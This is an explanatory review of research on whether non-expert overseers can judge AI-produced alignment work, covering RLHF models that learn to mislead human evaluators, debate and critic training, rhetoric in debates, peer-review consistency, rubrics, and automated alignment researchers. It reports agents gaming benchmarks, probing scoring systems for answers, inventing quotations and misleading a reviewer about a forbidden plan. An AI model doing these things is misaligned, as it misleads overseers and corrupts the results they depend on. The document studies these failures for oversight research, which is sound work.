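In most experiments so far, nobody had trained the AI on the judges' verdicts, so the judges saw a fairly ordinary sample of its mistakes. An organisation that relied on non-expert overseers would probably also train its AI systems on what those overseers approved. Its automated alignment researchers would then learn to write reports that the overseers accept, and a report with a flaw the overseers can't see would earn as much approval as a sound one.

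### What happens to the errors that remain

Training a model on a judge's approval discourages only the errors the judge catches, so as training goes on, a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the judge can't see. Approval becomes a less reliable sign of quality as optimisation pressure, the strength of selection for approval, increases. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

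The simplest kind of selection is to have a model write several answers and keep one that the judge approves. Suppose that all the answers are wrong, and that each has an independent probability *q* of getting past the judge. The probability that at least one of *n* answers gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Wrong answers tried | Judge who catches 60% | Judge who catches 90% | Judge who catches 99% |
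|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 92% | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 18% |
| 500 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% |

The weakest and strongest of these judges differ by 39 points with one attempt, by 87 with five, and hardly at all with 500. A judge's knowledge is therefore more valuable under moderate pressure than an ordinary test would suggest, but extreme pressure can defeat any judge who has a blind spot.

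The formula overstates the risk of misleading a judge who understands a type of mistake and will catch it every time, but understates the risk in training, where a model carries over what worked on one question to the next. This is especially a problem for judges with little subject knowledge, who have to rely more on cues such as tone and apparent rigour. A model that has learned to get those right can use them on any subject.

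Arcadia Alignment, a research group, measured this kind of selection in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each problem, and a weaker AI model judged them. On ten programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest raised its approval but lowered the share of solutions that were correct. Showing the judge a critic's comments removed this harm. On visual logic puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points, so selecting for approval can apparently help a lot when the judge's preferences are good enough. The main experiment used only 28 problems in all.

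### People checking a model trained for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a model on people's preferences. One small model answered two-option questions about QuALITY stories and argued for its choices, and another wrote programs.

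Human verdicts were too expensive to collect throughout training, so the researchers used automatic scores instead. For the stories, they tried two scoring models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

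The people who then evaluated the results were fairly well qualified. The 35 story evaluators were native English speakers from the freelance marketplace Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the story but had only three minutes per question. The ten program evaluators studied computer science or electronic engineering and had experience with Python, the language of the programs. They had ten minutes and could run the code.

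| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often, by 6 to 14 points. The rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the rise. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since people spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers still made more mistakes.

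Training had removed many of the signs people use to recognise bad work. The story model's arguments contained contradictions less often, and its invented evidence looked more relevant. The faulty programs became harder to read, so people depended more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, though that model's programs usually failed the evaluator's first test.

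In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed what the experiment shows after examining its code. They found that the training software had cut each story so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The scoring models received none of the story. The story model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the scoring models could not have recognised correct answers. When Chandna's team supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance.

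They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They suspect that length limits also encouraged dense code in the programs. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think Wen's figures greatly exaggerate its effect in ordinary training. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the information, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

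Chandna and colleagues are persuasive about ordinary training, but their findings make Wen's experiment more relevant to non-expert oversight. A scoring model without the story is much like a judge who can't assess the substance of a paper. It could reward only what sounded right, and training produced a model that sounded right. An automated researcher could do the work properly, which Wen's story model mostly couldn't. But if its judges can't tell sound work from work that only sounds right, their approval gives it little reason to do the work properly.

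Requiring several judges to agree may not help much. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model to satisfy three AI judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while its accuracy stayed the same. Another AI judge, not used in training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. The model had learned to convince AI judges in general, so checking its work with a new judge of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

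### Rhetoric in debates about detective puzzles

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway people even when the other side also argued its case. The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each laid out the facts, made its case and gave a rebuttal, without inventing evidence. The judges read only the debate.

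For each of four stories, the researchers made a plain debate and versions in which one side used one of four rhetorical styles: relying on the facts stated first, writing at greater length, using technical language or reasoning fallaciously. They gave each style to the right side in some debates and to the wrong side in others, to separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right. With two versions of each styled debate, this makes 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

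Each of 369 participants from Prolific judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. They sided with the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used one of the styles and 49.7% of the time when the opponent did. The average shift towards the speaker using the style is half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, and the study had too few judges per style, about 75, to show which styles worked.

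The researchers had also screened the debates, keeping a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it, and regenerating the rest. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from debates chosen for their influence, and unscreened long or technical prose may have less effect on average. Training would also select for influence, and much more thoroughly, so the screened debates are more useful for studying oversight. They also show that arguments selected for their effect on AI judges can sway people.

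A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the rhetoric. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's turns, so the opponent disputed the accusation but never pointed out a fallacy or asked for plainer language, which a debater trained to win would try to do. The study shows that hearing both sides isn't enough to protect a judge from rhetoric, but it did not test how much a responsive opponent would help.

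The judges also had little else to guide them. They identified the culprit in about 51% of both the manipulated and the plain debates, so they did no better than chance even without added rhetoric. Speaking order affected their accuracy more than the styles affected their choices. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Khan's judges did far better against arguments selected for persuasiveness, but in that study the honest debater could quote from the story.

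Warning people about rhetoric might make them harder to sway without making them more accurate. After giving their verdicts, 30% of participants who had read a manipulated debate could say which side had used one of the styles. This group had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they had identified the culprit no more often, because the manipulated side was right in half of the debates. Participants also reported noticing bias almost as often in plain debates (49%) as in manipulated ones (55%).

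### Training a critic alongside the model

Supporters of debate can reply that Liu's debaters followed a script, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed training both sides to win. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this with competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF trains a model on the verdicts of an AI judge instead of a person's. One Gemini model wrote solutions and played the critic, while a smaller Gemini model, kept fixed during training, was the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

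*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that, without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Solutions took on an authoritative tone, skipped steps or declared the problem faulty. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of them contained text written as if it came from the judge or the critic. The judge also checked less and less. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it repeated the solution's steps and accepted unjustified claims.

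With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. A model trained on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain was modest, but accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is more important. On a task without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method that gets worse after its peak is hard to use safely.

Where debate worked in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, it reduced judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. They argue that this error matters most in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second advocate did not produce the same benefit, so the judge needed opposition, not just more to read. Elasky's team did not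 train any model on these verdicts. Their experiment shows that a critic can make the training signal more accurate, but only the Google DeepMind experiment shows what happens when a model learns from that signal.

A critic trained to win can manipulate the judge as well. In early trials, the Google DeepMind critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. Limiting its objections to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that critics in debate training will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

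The results with the weakened judge are the most relevant to non-experts, because that judge probably couldn't solve the problems itself. It couldn't reason privately and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic mostly bluffed, often inventing quotations from the solution, and was easily persuasive. Letting the solver respond led the judge to pay more attention to the mathematics, but the solver's rebuttals also became more aggressive.

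In another trial, a critic learned to identify correct solutions reasonably well when researchers rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the ordinary judge of the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too stubborn. In either case, a truthful assistant may struggle to convey what it knows to an overseer who can't follow the subject.

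All the judges in both papers were AI models, and every task had an answer that a computer could check. People may be harder to exploit than AI judges because they don't share a model's training, or easier because they get tired and can't examine every step. The Google DeepMind researchers expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be substantially harder to detect on tasks without an objective answer, which include much of alignment research.

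### Would trained experts resist better?

The best reason to expect experts to resist persuasion better is that they can form a view before anyone tries to persuade them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests this with an AI judge. Training had made the judge accept most of the model's wrong answers when it only rated what it was shown. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2% of them in a check of 128 questions, even though it could still see the model's answer. Trained overseers could do something similar by writing down which comparisons an honesty test needs before reading how an agent ran it. Non-experts can't protect themselves this way, because they have no answer of their own to commit to.

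*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later paper by Elasky's team, reports that debate improves on consultancy only when the judge is above some threshold of capability. This is broadly consistent with Irving and Askell's guess that debate might help strong judges and harm weak ones, although the weak judges in this study mostly just failed to benefit.

But training doesn't guarantee that judges will resist persuasive arguments. Wen's programmers knew the language they were checking, and their rate of false approvals still rose by 18 points. In Liu's study, people who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others. People familiar with the particular style of argument they faced followed it as often as those who weren't. Those who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't. People rated their own experience, though,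 and knowing detective stories doesn't give them the facts of a particular case, such as who took a necklace. Liu and colleagues also cite research showing that trained courtroom judges give too much weight to the first information they receive.

A judge who is merely harder to convince may elicit more false arguments. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained a model to play a prosecutor and rewarded it for moving a juror towards conviction. The model came to use more false information and misrepresentation, with the largest increase when the juror was hard to persuade. An overseer who is suspicious enough to reject false arguments also needs to know enough to reward true ones.

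None of these studies showed the same persuasive arguments to both trained experts and non-experts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their evaluators' ability, Liu and colleagues had no group of trained experts, and the two debate papers had no human judges. A direct test would train one model on non-experts' approval and another on experts' approval, then give other experts plenty of time to grade both models' work.

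Until somebody does this, a non-expert's score on ordinary AI output is a poor guide to how well they would judge a model trained on their verdicts. An organisation could watch for the problem by regularly sending a sample of approved work to reviewers whose verdicts are never used in training. The extra judge in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* met that condition and still accepted 85% of the wrong answers, so the reviewers would also need knowledge that the first judges lacked, which for alignment research means keeping some trained overseers.

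## Checking whole research papers with AI help

The judges in the experiments on single questions knew exactly what they had to decide, and usually had a short list of answers to choose from. Someone reviewing a research paper has no such list and has to work out what might be wrong with the paper, including what it leaves out, such as a comparison that nobody ran.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested how AI affects this kind of work at seven one-day events in 2024, where 288 researchers checked published social science. The participants were master's and doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, professors, and researchers with doctorates who worked outside universities, so none were lay people. They all became co-authors of the study, regardless of how well they did.

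### Reproducing results and finding errors

The organisers formed 103 teams of about three people and gave each team an article from a leading journal, along with its data and code. Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for errors, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up.

Teams were randomly assigned to use no AI, to use ChatGPT however they liked, or to be "AI-led." The AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article or looking at the data and code themselves.

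| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Known errors missed (estimate) | 78% | 82% | 93% |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI. A major error is one that could affect the article's claims, such as a mistake in building the main variable. Both groups found about the same number of errors in how the original authors had prepared their data. The gap came from errors in the statistical analysis, such as code that didn't match the method in the article, and from transcription errors, such as a missing minus sign. But the differences for individual error types could be due to chance.

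The harm from AI help is also less certain than the count of major errors suggests. A few teams found many errors while most found few, and the teams without AI did especially well when they used the statistics program Stata. The organisers already knew of errors in some of the articles, and AI-assisted teams missed only about four percentage points more of these than teams without AI, a difference too small to be sure of. (The shares in the table are calculated from the study's overall average and its estimated differences between groups.) AI-assisted teams whose members had more experience with AI seemed to find errors faster, but there were too few such teams to tell. At best, the study shows that AI help made no clear difference to trained researchers. In later discussion groups, members of AI-assisted teams said that AI had sped up their work, but their teams had taken 93 minutes on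 average to reproduce the results, compared with 82 for teams without AI.

Reproducing a result is a weak check on whether it is right. The organisers had reproduced all the chosen results beforehand, including those from articles they knew contained errors. Code that merges two datasets wrongly produces the same wrong numbers every time it runs. This is why nearly all the teams without AI could reproduce the results and still miss most of the known errors.

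The AI-led teams are the closest test of what happens when an overseer depends on an AI's account of the work. Their members had the training to spot errors but could hardly use it, because everything they learned about the paper came through ChatGPT. A non-expert who can open the code but not follow it would be in a similar position, and would also know less about what to ask.

### Newer agents

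The AI-led teams' 37% success rate is now out of date, as Brodeur and colleagues expected. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI workflow that succeeded on 87% of 92 papers, including every paper whose data and code were accessible, though it handled only one family of statistical methods.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller randomised experiment with GPT-5.4. Five of the authors, all with master's degrees in data science, made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, 25 with an AI agent and 25 without AI. Working without AI took them 2.11 times as long. They ran out of time in five of the unaided attempts and in none of those with the agent. The agent did all the work itself in 19 of its 25 attempts.

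This is a large improvement on 2024, but the experiment measured speed, not whether anybody found errors in the papers. Many tests of AI agents have the same gap. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for using only papers that can be reproduced or replicated. Such benchmarks can't show whether an agent would recognise a paper that can't be, because an agent that declared every paper sound would always be right.

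Nadgir and colleagues also found that an agent's doubts don't reliably show which of its results need rechecking. Five agents completed 93% of a set of reproduction tasks on average, but rated their probability of being right at only 32%. None was clearly better than chance at telling its successes from its failures.

### How often trained reviewers agree

Testing whether non-experts can judge research as well as experts requires knowing how well experts judge it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees independently reviewed each of 882 papers submitted in 2021. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. Leike cited the agreement between the committees as evidence that research is easy to evaluate, but the organisers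 who ran the experiment were less positive about the results.

The paired committees' 77% overall agreement came largely from papers that neither accepted. Each committee accepted about 23% of papers, so a judge who rejected every paper unread would also have agreed with a committee about 77% of the time. Leike's other figure, 94% agreement about which papers deserved a talk or spotlight, has the same weakness. Across all pairs, one set of committees chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

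A fairer measure removes the agreement that chance would produce, which is about 65% at these acceptance rates:

(agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The committees achieved roughly a third of the possible improvement over chance, (0.77 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), while the judge who rejects everything achieves none.

Disagreement among experts also limits the score that anybody could get. Suppose that every paper has a correct verdict, and that each committee independently gets it wrong with probability *e*. The committees will then disagree with probability

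2*e*(1 − *e*).

Setting this to 0.23 gives an *e* of about 0.13. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a committee on only 87% of the papers. If an AI-assisted non-expert agreed with one committee's decisions 77% of the time, we could not tell from that score alone whether they were as good as a second committee or had rejected everything. An experiment on substitution would need at least two independent expert verdicts on each paper, to compare how often non-experts agree with experts and how often experts agree with one another.

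Some of the disagreement at NeurIPS was a matter of taste. After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers responsible for the disputed papers what the other committee had written. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. The responses covered about half of the disputed papers, and perhaps came from the more diligent reviewers. Conference reviewers also judge how new and interesting a paper is, and people may agree more about whether a result is reliable. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), an analysis of a similar experiment in 2014, attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion.

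Taste explains only part of the disagreement. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Trained reviewers looking at the same papers also flagged mostly different ones for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Like looking for errors, this requires reviewers to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

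Brodeur and colleagues scored reviewers by the real errors they found, which avoids relying on a committee's overall verdict but still counts only errors that some expert has already discovered. A single expert team can also be a low standard, since non-experts who matched the teams that worked without AI would miss more than three-quarters of the known errors. A safer standard is all the errors that several experts find between them when given plenty of time.

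### Expertise written into a rubric

Experts can make their judgement easier to apply by writing it down as a rubric, a set of criteria with scoring instructions. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models apply rubrics to open-ended work, including school essays, answers to advanced biology questions and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Experts had already scored all of the work, and the researchers measured how far the AI scores were from the expert scores.

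Dev and colleagues also recruited three non-experts to grade the essays and three to grade the biology answers. The essay graders were administrative assistants with no advanced writing expertise, who used the same rubric as the AI models but had no AI help. The best AI method matched and sometimes outperformed them, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Groups of three are too small to show what non-experts in general can do, and the researchers call this part a preliminary pilot. They recommend using AI graders to replace or supplement non-expert graders. So if a good rubric exists, non-experts may be the easiest people for an organisation to do without.

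The expertise was in the rubrics, which biologists with doctorates had written for each of the 48 biology questions. Each rubric listed between one and 22 things to look for in an answer, so a grader had to recognise whether they were present but didn't have to work out which things mattered. Three biologists with doctorates also scored the answers to provide the ground truth. Having AI models rewrite a rubric or break it into finer criteria generally gave worse results than using the original rubric in a single prompt.

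Rubrics can still save experts a lot of time. A trained overseer could write one for honesty tests, including, for instance, a check that the comparison model had the same training apart from the new method, and AI models could then apply it to thousands of experiments. A benchmark makes expertise reusable in much the same way. Rubrics save the most time on routine work, because they cover only the problems their authors thought of. A rubric would catch a file called scheming_test.py only if somebody had already realised that a file name could spoil a test.

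Some criteria also take expertise to apply. Brodeur and colleagues counted a robustness check as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the study's empirical strategy was valid. A careful reader could tell whether the check was already in the paper, but judging its relevance requires understanding the strategy and how it might fail.

Experts have to maintain these standards as well. Nadgir and colleagues re-examined a benchmark for reproducing papers and found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong answers in the key, and 20 tasks that agents could solve with a shortcut. Many of these faults were hard to see until agents became good enough to reach them. Dev and colleagues advise checking AI graders against subject experts before relying on the graders.

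### Reviewing AI-written machine-learning papers

None of these studies had AI-assisted non-experts review machine-learning or alignment papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did have experts review machine-learning papers that AI agents had written, and they compared the experts' objections with those of AI reviewers. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

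The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated, and they presented negative results as real findings when the experiments were too small to support them. A reviewer would not find these problems by rerunning the code, and would have to know how much evidence the question requires.

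The agents sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times and never received an acceptance, and the AI reviewers raised many of the issues that the human experts later raised. A non-expert who repeated the AI reviewers' verdict would therefore have reached the same decision as the experts. This is encouraging, but a fair test would also include sound papers, because both of these were bad and a reviewer who rejects everything would have done just as well.

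When criticized, the agents mostly added caveats to their findings and continued in the same direction. This would also make a non-expert's job harder, because a paper full of caveats may look careful to someone who can't tell that an experiment can't answer its question.

The human reviewers in this study were unusually well qualified because they had spent months on the same questions. Most trained overseers would know less about the question and might miss more. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have preferred their own approach.

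Material for testing non-experts on alignment papers is starting to appear. The *Alignment Journal* publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. Researchers could give the submitted versions to AI-assisted non-experts and see which of the reviewers' objections they also raise. They would also need a second group of trained reviewers, to find out how many of those objections another expert would raise.

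## Automated alignment research scored by benchmarks

The expert reviewers in Kirgis's study rejected the papers AI agents wrote on open-ended questions. Agents have done far better on alignment problems where a benchmark measures how well ideas work. In two Anthropic studies published in April and August 2026, the agents outscored human researchers. This is the best evidence so far that alignment research could be done with fewer trained people.

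### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a capable model learns a task from the judgements of a less capable one. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for future AI systems that know more than people do. The student should learn the task without copying the teacher's mistakes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

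They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's. For example, if a teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97, so the student performed almost as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

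The comparison favored the agents. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the people's code. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They never saw the correct answers, but each score revealed something about them, so the final result partly reflects how well the agents had fitted the test. Their performance on other tasks is a fairer measure.

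The results there were mixed. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking answers to mathematics problems and 0.47, still double the human baseline, on checking programs. Another leading method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programs, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains Anthropic's commercial models. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic described this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the paper it had recovered 0.78 on the original task, so the best method may still be untested at that scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that their set-up partly explains the small gain, since they tried only the simplest way of drawing out the model's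 preferences. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

### Shortcuts that raised the score

The researchers worked hard to make their tests difficult to cheat. In the coding test, for instance, they included equal numbers of right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that difficulty gave no clue to the answer, but the agents found other clues. They ran the programs to check whether they worked. They also sorted the programs by which AI model had written them and worked out which models were usually right. In the mathematics test, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher.

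Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up or down. Limiting submissions stopped this kind of exploit only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues found these entries and disqualified them. But they report that nobody on the team had predicted the hacks, and that agents found new hacks after the team patched the environment. Jan Leike was a co-author, so the team had plenty of research judgement.

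Testing on new data would not have exposed all of the hacks. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside, so an overseer who checked only whether the results held up on new problems would have approved them. To see what is wrong, the overseer has to remember the purpose of the experiment. Running a program is an excellent way to find out whether it works, but it counts as cheating here because it bypasses the supervisor, and the researchers want to know how a strong system can learn from weak supervision.

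A non-expert could probably apply the rule "the method must use the teacher" once someone has written it down, but it is harder to think of the rule when faced with an unexpected hack.

The study supports the principle that judging work is easier than producing it, at least for experts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. They expect this to change if agents keep optimising only for results, because the methods may become too strange to follow.

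### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* tested agents on a more practical job. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train bad behaviour out of small models, one kind at a time. The ten kinds included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards).

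Each agent read a survey of published methods, which other agents had compiled, then wrote a short description of its own method before it saw any results. AI monitors read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

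For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies *k* shares together and takes the *k*th root. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. One that fails to improve any single benchmark gets zero, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easy ones.

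The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also found improvements for almost every failure using Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour from another.

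### Agents and experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and could use AI to search for papers and help with writing, but the concept had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

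The agents saw a score after every attempt, but the researchers never saw one. A researcher whose idea damaged the model's general abilities too much received zero and had no chance to fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat the experiment as a direct comparison.

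The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it too high on average. Suppose 150 methods all have a true accuracy of 50% on a benchmark with 200 questions, roughly the size of those in the study. If their errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 59%. Combining several benchmarks reduces this effect. The effect is too small to explain the result for jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%, but it matters more where the two results were closer.

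The gap between the agents and the researchers was among the smaller ones on deception, although Anthropic's summary gives figures of 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea, according to the same summary. Both were based on training the model to answer under pressure as it did without pressure.

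The experiment's other finding casts more doubt on the value of expert input. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and both groups did about equally well. In a further test on jailbreaks, giving each of the five agents a different human idea didn't help either. The ideas made the agents' methods more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 attempts.

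This seems to remove a role that people still had in April, when they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was "the only meaningful role a human played" in the earlier study. Without these starting points, the agents converged on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had, instead of more than four times as much.

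But agents that aren't given a human idea to start from still depend on human ideas. In August, both groups began by reading the published research, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods used one published technique. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only who should choose the starting direction, not whether human ideas help at all. The result may differ for a problem that has no good published method.

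Clark's remark also leaves out the people who built the tests in April and threw out the entries that cheated.

### Catching cheats and training a stronger model

In August, AI took over much of the search for cheating. A monitor examined the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten methods used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some methods fell into more than one of these categories. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

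These are only the cases the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cheating, so it may have missed tricks it didn't recognise as cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that most of the cheating was caught, because the model's reasoning still tends to reveal its intentions, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

In the last experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data to help align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri's audits. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

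This is an impressive result for a method that needs so few resources, and it comes closer to real use than the work on small models. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same ten failures that the audits measured. The full training has to cover many other kinds of behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Sixty-five per cent on this measure doesn't mean the model was nine-tenths as well aligned as the released one.

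### The expertise in the benchmarks

A benchmark, like a rubric, records expert judgement. Somebody decides once which behaviour matters, what counts as an example of it and how to score it, and a computer can then apply those decisions to 1,601 methods. In both studies, alignment researchers had made these decisions before the agents started.

For the August study, the researchers inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark. They checked whether the answer key was right and whether the benchmark added anything the others lacked. They also checked whether bad responses really showed the behaviour being tested, since a small model may give a deceptive-looking answer because it misunderstood the question.

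Choosing which benchmark to hold back took similar judgement. It had to differ enough from the others that an agent couldn't pass it by learning their style, but it had to involve the same underlying problem. For example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction are both forms of deception, but a fix for one might not work for the other.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and scored the team on a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On a second benchmark it closed 2%, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12%. It closed 69% on the benchmark they had held back for the main study, so anyone who looked only at that result would have thought the method worked generally.

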